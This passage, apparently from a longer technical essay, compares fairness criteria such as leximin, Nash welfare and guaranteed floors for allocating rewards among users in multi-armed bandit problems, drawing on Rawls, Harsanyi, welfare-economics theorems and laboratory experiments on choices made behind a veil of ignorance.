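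Leximin requires less information than total reward in one respect, because it uses only comparisons of levels (who is better off than whom) and not the sizes of gains. Squaring every number leaves (4, 4) ranked above (1, 6) under leximin but reverses their ranking by total, from 8 against 7 to 32 against 37. Ranking by total, however, does not require comparing levels, because adding 100 to all of B's numbers never changes which allocation has the highest total, though it may change who is worst off. In a bandit problem, leximin's informational advantage is smaller, because the planner has to average random rewards before comparing users, and an average depends on the sizes of gains and losses.

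Unlike plain maximin, leximin also satisfies separability, which means that users unaffected by a choice cannot change how the options rank. Sakamoto (2020) recalls in *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being* that, when well-being is fully comparable between people, any rule satisfying strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and an equity condition much weaker than Hammond's must be either leximin or a rule that ranks options by total well-being, possibly with some other criterion for breaking ties. This result does not cover power means, because their rankings depend on where the well-being scale has its zero, which full comparability in this sense treats as arbitrary.

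### Harsanyi's counterexamples

Harsanyi tested the difference principle on cases in which the worst-off person barely benefits. In the first, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer. Harsanyi says that under the principle the drug should go to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate, while by common sense it should go to the patient who would recover fully.

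The example is less clear than he suggests. If reward means remaining life and the untreated patient dies at once, the minimum is zero whoever gets the drug, so leximin saves the healthier patient, who would live longer. But the objection applies fully if the doctor can draw lots. Suppose the drug would give the healthier patient 40 years and the cancer patient six months. To equalise their expected rewards, the doctor would have to give the cancer patient an almost 99 per cent chance of getting the drug, and each patient could then expect about six months.

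In his second case, which does not need a lottery, society has a surplus that it cannot divide. It can either teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or train someone with a severe intellectual disability, who might learn to tie their shoelaces. The second person is worse off either way, so maximin requires funding the training. In a third case, a very expensive treatment would slightly improve one disabled person's condition, but only if others went without higher education. The difference principle requires the treatment no matter how many people lose their education or how much they wanted it.

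Rawls replied in his 1974 article, which Harsanyi quotes in a postscript, that maximin "is a macro not a micro principle", so it does not govern how a doctor should treat patients or a university should treat students. Harsanyi answered that the examples do not depend on scale. A country must also decide whether its health budget should favour the patients who would benefit most or those who are most hopelessly ill, a choice that affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked how many people a situation must involve before different moral principles apply.

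This answer works against a distinction based on numbers, but Rawls was distinguishing the design of institutions from decisions made within them. He also assumes that everyone's physical needs and mental capacities fall within a normal range, which puts all three cases outside his theory. The assumption protects the difference principle, but it has the serious drawback of excluding many of the people who are most plausibly the worst off.

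Rawls has a better reply in the case of the mathematician. He considers a similar objection, that a billion dollars for the rich might depend on whether the poor gain or lose a penny, and denies that real societies face such choices. When the better-off gain a great deal, institutions can usually transfer part of it to the worse-off. The difference principle permits spending more on gifted students if this improves the long-term prospects of the least favoured, so it would favour educating the mathematician if that eventually paid for better support for the disabled person. Harsanyi's example excludes this by assumption, and Rawls later argued that a genuine counterexample has to respect the institutional background his theory assumes.

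Harsanyi also objects that the principle would forbid any generation to save for the next. Technology will make later generations richer anyway, so saving transfers resources from the poor to the rich. Rawls dealt with this problem by assuming that the parties care about their descendants, which Harsanyi calls ad hoc. Harsanyi admits that utilitarianism can require too much saving, more than half of national income on some plausible assumptions. Early users make a similar investment when they try uncertain arms and later users benefit from what the planner learns.

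Even Harsanyi accepts maximin as an approximation in fields such as optimal taxation, where economists can use it without knowing exactly how much utility each person gets from money.

Harsanyi's counterexamples are harder to answer for bandit problems than they were for Rawls, because the planner usually cannot tax A's reward and give the proceeds to B. Suppose a round of help is worth 10 to A but only 0.01 to B. The maximin planner gives B 99.9 per cent of the rounds, and each user averages just under 0.01. If help is worth nothing to B, leximin gives every round to A, who then averages 10. Harsanyi complained that maximin choices can depend entirely on remote possibilities, and here the whole allocation depends on whether B gains a hundredth of a unit or nothing. A planner estimating that gain from noisy rewards may need a very long time to tell the difference.

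## The case for a compromise, and what people choose in experiments

When a round of help is worth 10 to A and only 0.01 to B, a maximin planner gives B 99.9 per cent of the rounds, and a planner who maximises the total gives B none. One compromise is to count everybody's gains but give more weight to users who have less, as Nash welfare and the power means do. Another is to guarantee each user a minimum and then maximise the total. In this example, Nash welfare splits the rounds evenly. If each user is guaranteed a fifth of the most they could get, B gets a fifth of the rounds and A gets the rest.

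### Giving more weight to users who have less

Prioritarians give extra weight to the worse off but do not object to inequality as such, so they see no benefit in lowering A's reward if B gains nothing from it. A power mean quantifies this extra weight. A small extra reward to a user who already has u raises the score in proportion to u^(p−1). If A has ten times as much as B, a small gain for B counts about 3 times as much as the same gain for A at p = ½, 10 times as much under Nash welfare and 100 times as much at p = −1.

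These weights determine how much waste the planner accepts in a transfer. The Pigou–Dalton principle covers only transfers without waste. If A is ten times as well off as B, a planner using Nash welfare also accepts small transfers in which almost nine-tenths of the amount is lost. Hammond equity counts a change as an improvement even if A falls from 1,000 to 100 and B rises only from 1 to 1.01. The Nash planner rejects this change because the product drops from 1,000 to 101, but a planner using p = −1 accepts it because the score rises slightly, from 1.998 to just under 2. A power mean can therefore come close to maximin at an ordinary value of p.

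Utilitarians can use the same formulas to add up utilities. For them, the right p is partly a factual matter, which a planner could investigate by observing the risks people take. Prioritarians whose numbers already measure well-being cannot settle p this way, because the extra weight they give to the worse off is a moral judgement.

### Nash welfare and proportional shares

Hossain, Micha and Shah (2021), in *Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, brought Nash welfare into bandit problems with several users. In their example with ten users and two arms, four users get a reward of 1 from the first arm and nothing from the second, and the other six get the reverse. Maximising the total means always choosing the second arm, so four users get nothing. Maximin gives each arm half the rounds. Maximising Nash welfare gives the first arm 40 per cent of the rounds and the second 60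 per cent, in proportion to the number of users who like each.

The gap between Nash welfare and maximin widens as the groups become more unequal in size. If 99 users like one arm and a single user likes the other, maximin still gives each arm half the rounds, for a total expected reward of 50 per round. Nash welfare gives the lone user's arm one round in a hundred, which raises the total to about 98.

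Hossain and colleagues mention a more general form of this proportionality. Suppose a group of users could take a share of the rounds equal to its share of the population and choose the arms in those rounds for itself. Under the Nash allocation, no group could make all its members better off this way. Economists say that such an allocation is in the core. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let the users' average rewards be u₁, …, uₙ under the Nash allocation and v₁, …, vₙ under some alternative. Moving a small fraction of the rounds to the alternative changes the logarithm of the Nash product in proportion to (v₁/u₁ + … + vₙ/uₙ) − n.
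2. The Nash allocation already maximises the product, so this change cannot be positive. The ratios therefore add up to at most n.
3. If a group of s users could do better with only s/n of the rounds, each member's ratio would be more than n/s. The group's ratios alone would then add up to more than n, which is impossible.

Nash welfare is the only power mean that does not depend on each user's units, which also makes it attractive when nobody can compare users' rewards, as when viewers rate programmes on private scales. It still needs a meaningful zero for each user. Suppose that in the original example, where help is worth 10 to A and 2 to B, B also receives 1 per round from another source. Counting that income raises A's share of the rounds from a half to three-quarters. If help is worth nothing to one user, every allocation has a product of zero, so the planner needs a rule for breaking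 ties, as under plain maximin.

### Learning to maximise Nash welfare

A planner learning under Nash welfare looks for the best mixture of arms rather than the best arm. In each round, the algorithms of Hossain and colleagues set a probability for each arm, draw one arm according to these probabilities and observe every user's reward. Regret is the shortfall in the Nash product. Their version of UCB has regret of order √T, the best possible rate, but they did not know how to compute its choices efficiently, because it adds a margin for uncertainty to the whole Nash product, which makes the product hard to maximise.

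*An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret* (Jones, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2023) solved this problem by instead adding a margin to each user's estimated reward from each arm. Standard optimisation methods can then find the best mixture, and regret is of order √(nkT) + nk, ignoring logarithms.

This bound is less reassuring than it looks, because a product of many numbers below 1 is tiny. With ten users averaging 0.5 each, the Nash product is about 0.001, so even a planner who got nothing for anybody would have a regret of only about 98 after 100,000 rounds. That is far below √(nkT), which is about 2,200 with five arms. The guarantee becomes informative only after some 50 million rounds. Jones and colleagues' proof uses this property to set aside rounds in which many users' expected rewards are well below 1, because the product is then nearly zero.

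Wang and Xu (2026), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits*, removed the central planner. Each user picks arms and exchanges estimates with neighbours over a network whose links change over time. Their upper bound is of order T^(3/4) for Nash welfare and √T for a separate efficiency objective, and they attribute the difference to fairness. Comparing two upper bounds cannot establish that, because a better algorithm or proof might close the gap. The rate for Nash welfare is √T with a central planner.

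### Maximising the total above a floor

Nash welfare gives no user a guarantee of any particular size. Suppose two users like opposite arms, and one is entitled to a third of their best possible reward and the other to two-thirds. Nash welfare gives each of them half. Manupriya and colleagues use this example to motivate a model in which the planner sets the guarantees directly. For each user i there is a fraction cᵢ between 0 and 1, and the constraint is

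user i's expected reward per round ≥ cᵢ × user i's mean reward from their favourite arm.

The planner maximises the total among the mixtures of arms that satisfy this for everyone. In the original helper example, with both fractions at one-fifth, A gets 80 per cent of the rounds and averages 8, while B averages 0.4. If both fractions exceed a half, no mixture satisfies both guarantees, because A and B want opposite things. Guarantees can always be met if the fractions add up to at most 1, since the planner can play each user's favourite arm for that user's fraction of the rounds.

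This model measures both fairness regret and reward regret. Fairness regret adds up every shortfall below a guarantee, over all users and rounds, and a surplus in one round does not cancel a shortfall in another. Reward regret is the total reward from the best mixture that respects the guarantees, minus the total the planner achieves. It can be negative, because a planner can raise the total by breaking the guarantees. If the planner sends the helper to A for 100 rounds, fairness regret is 40 and reward regret is −160.

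Manupriya and colleagues' algorithm, RewardFairUCB, works as follows:

1. Try every arm about √T times.
2. For each user and arm, calculate a high estimate (the average reward so far plus a margin) and a low estimate (the average minus the margin).
3. Find the mixture with the largest total according to the high estimates. Each user's high estimate under the mixture must be at least cᵢ times the largest of that user's low estimates.
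4. Draw an arm from the mixture, record everyone's rewards and return to step 2.

Step 3 makes the guarantees easier to meet so that the best fair mixture almost certainly remains among the options. The proof for total reward requires this. But the planner may also choose mixtures that fall short of the true guarantees, especially early on, when the margins are wide.

The bounds reflect this choice. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reward regret after T rounds is at most √T and fairness regret at most T^(3/4), or 1,000 and about 32,000 after a million rounds. No algorithm can guarantee less than order √T for either. A cruder method, which tests the arms first and then commits to a mixture, has a bound of T^(2/3) for both kinds of regret, or 10,000 over the same period. The proof of that bound covers only two arms and equal fractions of at most a half. In a simulation based on film ratings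 from 6,039 people, the cruder method had lower fairness regret but higher reward regret than RewardFairUCB. A planner who cares more about the guarantees than the total may therefore prefer the cruder method.

### A number the model does not supply

Supporters of maximising the total can object that a power mean of utilities with p below 1, like maximin, violates one of the premises of Harsanyi's theorem. A defender of maximin can object that B still averages only 0.33 per round at p = ½, and 0.4 with a guarantee of one-fifth. Under that guarantee, once B has 0.4, the planner gives B's further gains no more weight than A's, although A has twenty times as much.

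Either critic can also object that there is no mathematical reason to set p to ½ rather than −1, or the guarantee to a fifth rather than two-fifths. As the guaranteed fraction rises from zero to a half, A's share of the rounds falls from all of them to half, and the algorithm works equally well throughout. Maximising the total and maximising the minimum need no such number, so they are harder to adjust to suit whoever is choosing.

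The objection is weaker for Nash welfare if users' rewards are incomparable, because incomparability singles out p = 0. It is also weaker for a floor set outside the model, such as by a contract or the cost of basic necessities. But such sources often support an absolute floor rather than a fraction of each user's best possible reward. Guaranteeing B an average of 1 per round takes half the rounds, while guaranteeing B one-fifth of its best possible reward takes a fifth of the rounds, whatever they are worth. Raising a common absolute floor as high as possible leads to maximin, with 1.67 each.

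### Groups that chose before they knew their incomes

Researchers have also asked people to choose between these rules without knowing how they will fare. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) tested whether people in something like Rawls's original position would agree unanimously on a principle, and whether it would be the difference principle. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports the full series of experiments, with students in Canada, the United States and Poland.

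Each group of five had four principles to consider, and could add others:

- maximise the lowest income (the floor);
- maximise the average income;
- maximise the average, subject to a minimum income that the group sets;
- maximise the average, subject to a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

In most of the experiments, the students first passed a test on the principles and practised choosing among them for small sums of money. They then discussed the options for as long as they liked, about 25 minutes on average, and voted by secret ballot. If they agreed on a principle, the experimenters picked an income distribution that fitted it and assigned each student at random to a place in that distribution. Otherwise the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

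About three-quarters of the 81 groups that chose a principle chose to maximise the average subject to a minimum income. Ten chose to maximise the average alone, and one chose to maximise the floor. Groups agreed easily. Seven Polish groups failed to agree, but the experimenters had mistakenly cut off their discussion after five minutes. All 76 groups that needed a unanimous decision and didn't have this time limit reached one.

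One of the practice problems helps to explain the result. If the five income classes are equally large, the principles select these distributions:

| Principle | Lowest income | Highest income | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the average | $12,000 | $32,000 | $21,600 |
| Maximise the average, with a minimum of $13,000 | $14,000 | $31,000 | $21,200 |
| Maximise the floor | $15,000 | $21,000 | $18,200 |

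Maximising the floor gives the poorest class $1,000 more than the second row does, and the average person $3,000 less. In the discussions, students worried about people going hungry, but also wanted to reward work and keep their own chance of a high income. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote Hare's view that Rawls's arguments for maximin really support insurance against calamity, which a minimum income provides at a lower cost.

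The result is evidence against the prediction that people would choose the difference principle, but it is weaker evidence against Harsanyi than it seems, because his chooser maximises average utility, while the students' second option was to maximise average income. If utility is the logarithm of income, a Harsanyian would also choose the middle row of the table, as would someone using Nash welfare. A vote for a minimum income could therefore come from a prudent utilitarian or a prioritarian, as well as from someone who believes in a right to a minimum.

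Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated the experiment with groups of AI agents in place of students. The agents also favoured maximising average income with a guaranteed minimum, and by a substantially larger margin than people did. Their choices depended on the language model used and on the language of each agent's persona description. These results are poor evidence about human values, since the models may have learned from texts that discuss the original experiment. They are more relevant to anyone who plans to let AI agents negotiate over resources on people's behalf.

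### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

Other experiments have found much more support for helping the worst-off. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, ran five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four in which everyone harvested trees from their own field, and some fields had far more trees than others. The participant chose whether an AI assistant should collect as many trees as possible by working in the rich fields, or help the most disadvantaged players. Some participants knew which field they had, and others chose behind a veil of ignorance.

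Most of those behind the veil told the assistant to help the disadvantaged. In the second study, the veil multiplied the odds of this choice by 2.6. For example, if 40 per cent of people would make the choice knowing their position, about 63 per cent would make it behind the veil. The effect appeared in four of the five studies, with multiples between 2.2 and 9.3. It was not statistically significant in the other study, where the researchers showed the outcomes as charts and called the rules "Principle A" and "Principle B". Describing a rule as helping the disadvantaged may therefore explain part of the effect.

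Weidinger and colleagues then assigned participants to a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some participants would now gain by switching. Of those in this group who had first chosen to help the disadvantaged, 66 per cent kept to their choice if they had made it behind the veil, compared with 30 per cent if they had known their position. Of those in the group who had first chosen the largest harvest, only about three in ten kept to it, with or without the veil. These results fit Rawls's claim that people can live with a principle that protects the worst-off, but they are weak evidence for it because the second round was hypothetical.

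### Why the experiments disagree

The two sets of results are compatible. Someone whose first choice is a minimum income, and whose second is to help the worst-off, would vote against maximin in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment and for it in Weidinger and colleagues', which did not offer a minimum as an option. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing such mixed rules. Their experiment offered only two options, so it also cannot distinguish support for maximin from support for a power mean, since both can favour the poorer fields.

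The procedures also differed. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students had to persuade four other people, and many talked about incentives to work, which played no part in the choice of an assistant's rule. The stakes were small in both cases. The students' practice choices paid $1 for every $10,000 of income, and the harvest bonus was at most £1.50. Rawls's argument concerns a person's prospects over a whole life, when the worst outcome might be unbearable. Frohlich and Oppenheimer varied the stakes, for example by giving some groups a $40 credit and making them choose how to distribute losses from it, but no laboratory can offer stakes close to a lifetime's income.

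Claure, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, studied how people react to an allocation rather than which principle they choose. Pairs of people played Tetris together online, and a bandit algorithm decided who controlled the pieces in each of 30 turns. It favoured the better player but guaranteed each player at least 25, 33 or 50 per cent of the turns, depending on the pair. The analysis covered 282 players.

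Weaker players trusted the system more with a 33 per cent guarantee than with 25 per cent. Trust did not differ significantly between 50 and 25 per cent, and perceived fairness did not differ significantly between guarantees. Some weaker players thought a better partner should get more turns because the aim was a high team score. Team scores did not differ significantly, though the median was higher with larger guarantees, perhaps because weaker players made less effort when they had few turns.

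These findings are tentative, and they concern turns rather than rewards. A weaker player with half the turns may still score far less than their partner. The findings suggest that treating each arm's average reward as fixed, as most bandit models do, can be a mistake when the arms are people. If players get worse when neglected, even a planner who cares only about the total reward has a reason to give them more turns.

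### What choices can justify

Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that choices made under impartial conditions have moral authority, because ignorance of one's own place removes bias. Their procedure makes it hard for people to favour themselves, but a person behind a veil may still choose a minimum income out of caution for themselves rather than fairness to others. Weidinger and colleagues found that mentions of fairness in participants' explanations predicted their choices much better than attitudes to risk did, although people who explain a choice afterwards may prefer to cite fairness. They also describe an experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch that separates the two motives more directly. Her participants gave more priority to the worst outcome when it could fall on someone else than when they alone bore the risk.

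Impartial reflection does not always lead people to agree, either. UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile* describes an experiment by the economist Michael Kurschilgen, who prompted some participants to state their moral views behind a veil of ignorance. This made their later choices less selfish but increased the disagreement between those who valued equality and those who valued efficiency.

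People can agree on something unjust, so even a unanimous choice would not prove that a principle is right. Choices are better evidence for the factual claims in a moral argument, such as Rawls's claim that the losers under a total-reward rule would not willingly support it. They can also show that a rule is acceptable enough to work, which matters to a public body whatever moral theory it holds.

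The experiments are less helpful for choosing the missing number. The North American groups that chose a minimum income set it at between $10,000 and $11,500 on average, depending on the university, slightly above the $10,000 that Frohlich and Oppenheimer treat as the poverty line. The Polish groups set it at nearly $20,000.

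## Where the minimum is taken: before or after chance, in each round or over the whole run

If a planner tosses a fair coin to give one indivisible prize, worth 1, to user A or user B, each user's expected reward is ½, but one of them will get nothing. Taking the smallest of the users' expected rewards (the minimum of expectations) gives ½, while averaging the smallest reward in each outcome (the expectation of the minimum) gives 0. Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe the same division across welfare economics between ex ante criteria, which apply before the uncertainty resolves, and ex post criteria, which apply afterwards.

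If Xᵢ is user i's reward, then

E[min(X₁, …, Xₙ)] ≤ min(E[X₁], …, E[Xₙ]).

This holds because in every outcome the smallest reward is no larger than user 1's, so its average is no larger than user 1's average. The same is true of every other user, including the one with the lowest expected reward. The two sides are equal exactly when that user is always worst off or tied for worst off, so they are equal whenever nothing is random, as in the helper example.

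The gap between the minimum of expectations and the expectation of the minimum depends on whether users are lucky at the same time. If a fair coin toss gives one of two users a reward of 1 and the other nothing, the minimum of expectations is ½ but the expectation of the minimum is 0. If the toss instead gives both users 1 or both nothing, both quantities are ½. Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, suggest that many people would prefer the second gamble, and show that no criterion based only on each person's expected utility can express this preference.

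### Diamond's coin toss

Diamond's objection to the independence axiom concerned a prize of this kind. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes his example, in which a government can give an indivisible good to A or toss a coin for it between A and B, who are identical. The government has no reason to favour either person, so it is indifferent between A having the good and B having it. Independence implies that replacing "B gets the good" in the toss with the equally good result "A gets the good" leaves the value of the toss unchanged. But A then gets the good whichever way the coin lands, so the original toss can be no better than giving the good to A.

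Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives B a "fair shake" (quoted in Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023, *Fairness and risk attitudes*). A planner using the minimum of expectations agrees, because the gift scores 0 and the toss scores ½. This preference violates independence. A planner using the expectation of the minimum satisfies independence but scores both options 0.

Lotteries can have other advantages. Epstein and Segal recall the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots, because this puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality. Anyone who cares only about outcomes can accept the point about partiality, since biased officials make worse choices. The point about equal footing is Diamond's, and it applies even if the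 official is impartial.

### Two each, or a toss for five

A slightly different choice shows that both forms of the maximin objective have a drawback. The planner can either give A and B 2 each or toss a coin to decide who gets 5 and who gets nothing. We assume that both users care only about their expected reward.

| | Minimum of expectations | Expectation of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 each | 2 | 2 |
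| Toss for 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

A planner using the minimum of expectations tosses the coin, although it knows that one user will get 5 and the other 0, which it ranks below 2 each. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, objects to this with an example about climate change. In the example, either the low latitudes suffer and the extreme latitudes gain, or the reverse, and the final distribution of well-being is much worse either way. If nobody's expected well-being falls, a planner that looks only at expectations concludes that climate change is harmless, even though it knows that the result will be a disaster. This violates dominance, the principle that an option cannot be better if it is certain to turn out worse.

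A planner that maximises the expectation of the minimum chooses 2 each, although both users would prefer the toss. Fleurbaey considers this the lesser fault. Both users want the toss only because neither knows who will lose, and the loser would have preferred 2 had they known. The planner already knows how the rewards will be distributed but not which user will lose, and that should make no difference to an impartial planner.

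Users' agreement to a gamble deserves more weight when they all share the same luck. If the toss gave both users 5 or both nothing, neither would lose so that the other could win. The expected minimum would be 2.5, and the planner would accept the gamble.

Fleurbaey also extends Hammond's theorem to uncertain prospects. The resulting ranking orders the rewards in each outcome from lowest to highest, averages the lowest rewards across outcomes, then the second-lowest, and so on, and compares the lists of averages by leximin. It is the only ranking that satisfies anonymity, dominance, a version of Hammond equity, and strong Pareto for prospects in which users keep the same order in every outcome. Leximin applied to each user's expected reward satisfies all of these conditions except dominance.

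His defence works less well when only one user takes a risk. Suppose B gets 2 whatever happens, and A can either take 2 for certain or gamble on an even chance of 5 or 0. A wants to gamble and B loses nothing by it, but the gamble lowers the expected minimum from 2 to 1, so the planner refuses. If B got 10 instead, the gamble would raise the expected minimum from 2 to 2.5 and the planner would agree. Fleurbaey regards this as a more serious problem than the disagreement over the toss, because whether A may take a private gamble should not depend on B's reward. He proves that a planner who respects dominance and also allows such gambles must rank options by a weighted sum of expected rewards, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

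### Counting the chance as part of the reward

The philosopher John Broome offers a way to value the coin toss without giving up independence. A full description of the outcomes should distinguish losing after a fair toss from never having had a chance. If having had a fair chance is worth 0.1 to the loser, the toss leaves the worst-off user with 0.1 and the gift leaves them with 0. A planner using the expectation of the minimum then prefers the toss. Broome does not think this makes fairness a matter of maximising utility, and he argues in *Selecting people randomly* (Broome, 1984) that a utilitarian account of random selection is inadequate.

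Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in redescribing the outcomes, but point out that anyone who does so must specify exactly what to add and show that the additions do not lead to contradictions. In their own theory, people can value chances for their own sake. For two patients who need the same kidney, a half chance of getting it might be worth more than half as much as the kidney. If it is worth 0.6 of a kidney to each patient, the lottery is worth 1.2 in total, so even a planner who adds up the patients' prospects would hold the lottery.

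A bandit algorithm could not learn either of these values from its usual feedback, which records what a user received but not what they might have received. Its designer would have to choose the value of a chance, or use the minimum of expectations, which gives full credit for chances.

### When to plan, and whether to toss again

Suppose one coin toss decides, for the whole run, which of users A and B gains 10 from each round of help and which gains 2. If the planner applies maximin after seeing the result, each user averages 1.67 per round. If it commits before the toss to always helping the user who gains 10, each user expects 5 per round. The best plan under maximin therefore depends on when the planner chooses it. A planner maximising the total helps the user who gains 10 in either case, so timing makes no difference to its choice here. Myerson (1981) studied this dependence on timing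 in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*. He proved that only utilitarian rules satisfy both Pareto optimality and a linearity condition that has a natural interpretation in terms of timing.

The advance commitment is hard to keep. After the toss, one user is certain to get nothing, and a planner who reconsiders the problem will switch to 1.67 each. In Diamond's example, the expected rewards are 1 and 0 once A has won, so a planner who reconsiders would prefer to toss again after every toss and would never hand over the prize. Fleurbaey lists Myerson, Broome and Hammond among those who raised this objection.

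Epstein and Segal reply that the planner should not start again after the toss, because the toss has settled the equal claims that A and B had before it. To act consistently, the planner must keep judging from the standpoint before the toss, which includes the outcomes that might have happened.

One of their examples involves two people, one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health adds 10 to a person's utility, the first unit of money adds 2 and the second adds 1. The planner tosses a coin for the health and can either split the money or give it all to the loser:

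| | Each expects, before the toss | Winner, after the toss | Loser, after the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the money | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| All the money to the loser | 6.5 | 10 | 3 |

Epstein and Segal score the two plans by the product of utilities, but the better plan also changes after the toss under maximin. Before the toss, splitting the money is better. Afterwards, a planner starting afresh would give it all to the loser, raising the minimum from 2 to 3. Keeping to the original plan is consistent, but the loser then has less money because of a chance of health that they didn't win.

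Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues found in *When Fair Isn't Fair* that people often do switch. Participants most commonly chose the ex ante fair option when they decided beforehand, and changed to the ex post fair option when they decided afterwards. This may be inconsistency, or it may show that people care about more than the consequences of a choice.

Harsanyi asked why an official lottery should be fairer than the natural lottery that distributes talents at birth. Epstein and Segal answer that another lottery may be unnecessary after the natural one, but this depends on when the planner starts counting, which their model leaves open. A bandit model assumes that counting starts in round one, so users' earlier advantages do not affect their expected rewards from the run unless the designer includes them.

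### One round or the whole run

The worst-off user's reward also depends on the period over which the planner measures it. Suppose there are two users, A and B, and two arms, worth exactly 1 and 0.1, and each user gets a different arm in every round. One user always gets 0.1, so the minimum in each round is 0.1 whatever the planner does. But if A and B take turns with the better arm, both average 0.55 over the run.

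Harada, Ito and Sumita (2025) use an example like this in *Bandit Max-Min Fair Allocation*, which concerns a company that repeatedly rents out items such as clothes, watches or cars and learns from each customer's feedback. They criticise models that take the minimum in each round and add up the results. One such model is in *Heterogeneous Multi-player Multi-armed Bandits* (Shi, Xiong and colleagues, 2021), which scores each round by the sum of the users' rewards or another function, such as the minimum. It measures regret against repeating the best single assignment in every round. With arms worth 1 and 0.1, always giving A the better arm is one of the best assignments by this standard, even though B gets a tenth as much as A.

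The minimum can be taken before or after chance, and in each round or over the whole run, which gives four versions of the objective. "Before chance" means the planner computes expected rewards before the run starts. The table shows the average score per round over 100 rounds.

| Policy | Each round, after chance | Each round, before chance | Whole run, after chance | Whole run, before chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
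| A always gets the better arm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One coin toss, then no change | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| A new coin toss every round | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Taking turns | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

If the minimum is taken over users' expected rewards for the whole run, a single coin toss at the start scores as well as taking turns, although it leaves one user with the worse arm permanently. Lim and colleagues use this objective. They want to prevent any user from consistently getting poor results, and their policy, EgalUCB, does so by rotating the arms among the users. But the objective does not require rotation, since a single lottery would satisfy it equally well. More generally, if every user values the arms alike, the planner can assign the n users to n places by lot at the start and then maximise the total reward. Each user expects exactly 1/n of that total, however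 unequal the places turn out to be.

Measuring rewards over the whole run makes sense if a good round can make up for a bad one, as it roughly can with waiting times. It makes less sense for meals or pain relief, because extra food on Friday does not undo hunger on Monday. Adding up each round's minimum also suits a team whose members cannot move on until the slowest has finished.

The minimum over the whole run is never smaller than the sum of the minimums in each round, because every user gets at least the minimum each time. The difference can be very large. If there are fewer items than users, in each round somebody gets nothing, so the sum is 0, but rotating the items among users can give everyone a positive total. Repeating a single allocation would leave somebody with nothing over the whole run. Harada and colleagues therefore measure regret against a planner who knows the mean values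 and can change the allocation from round to round.

### How far repetition closes the gap

Now let A and B toss a fair coin in every round for a prize worth 1. Each user expects to win T/2 prizes. If A wins W of them, the user with fewer has T/2 − |W − T/2|. The average distance between W and T/2 is close to √(T/(2π)), so the expectation of the minimum is about

T/2 − √(T/(2π)).

With one toss, the worst-off user gets nothing. With 100 tosses, they get about 46 prizes on average, against an expected 50 for each user, and with 10,000 tosses, about 4,960 against 5,000. The gap in prizes grows, but the gap per round falls from 0.5 to 0.04 to 0.004.

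Alternating the prize removes the gap. After 100 rounds each user has 50 prizes, which is the best possible score for the whole run under both forms. Diamond's problem is therefore most serious for goods that come only once, such as a kidney.

Repetition also reduces the effect of luck in the rewards themselves, as when a machine that is fast on average happens to be busy. Harada and colleagues prove a general lemma about this for m items per round, each with a value between 0 and 1. For each user, the lemma compares two totals over the run. One is the value the user actually got from the items they received, and the other is the sum of the mean values of the same items. The lemma states that the expected smallest actual total and the expected smallest mean-value total differ by at most an amount of order m√(T ln T). The idea of the proof is as follows:

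1. The planner assigns an item before seeing its value in that round. The difference between the actual value and the mean therefore averages zero, whatever happened earlier.
2. Over many rounds these differences mostly cancel. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded random amounts is likely to stray from its mean, makes it very unlikely that a user's two totals differ by more than about m√(T ln T).
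3. Adding up these small probabilities over the n users shows that a larger difference is unlikely for any of them.
4. If no user's two totals differ by more than some amount δ, the smallest actual total and the smallest mean-value total cannot differ by more than δ either. In symbols, |min aᵢ − min bᵢ| ≤ max |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

The published proof differs at the second step, where it compares each total with the user's overall expected reward. This comparison fails if early luck decides all the later assignments, because the mean-value total can then be far from its expectation. Comparing the two totals directly avoids the problem and gives a bound of the same order. The direct comparison uses a version of Hoeffding's inequality that allows later rounds to depend on earlier ones.

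For one item, √(T ln T) is about 300 at 10,000 rounds and 3,700 at a million, or 0.03 and 0.004 per round. If the planner follows a fixed timetable, such as serving users in turn, each user's mean-value total is their expected reward. The lemma then bounds the gap between the two forms of the objective, so the choice between them hardly matters over a long run.

The lemma does not help when there is a single lottery at the start. With arms worth 1 and 0.1, the loser's actual total and mean-value total are both 0.1 × T, which is consistent with the lemma. But each user expected 0.55 × T before the draw, and the loser falls short of that by 0.45 per round, however long the run. More rounds even out luck only if the lottery is redrawn during the run or the planner corrects for its result.

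### Keeping running totals

How much a round adds to the minimum over a whole run depends on what the users already have, so the minimum, unlike the total reward, is not a sum of separate scores for each round. Suppose there are two arms, worth 1 and 0.1, and users A and B each get one of them in every round. If A gets the better arm in the first round, the minimum is 0.1. If A gets it again in the second, the totals are 2 and 0.2, and the minimum rises by 0.1. If B gets it instead, both totals are 1.1 and the minimum rises by 1. Giving B the better arm in the first round would have raised the minimum by only 0.1, a tenth as much.

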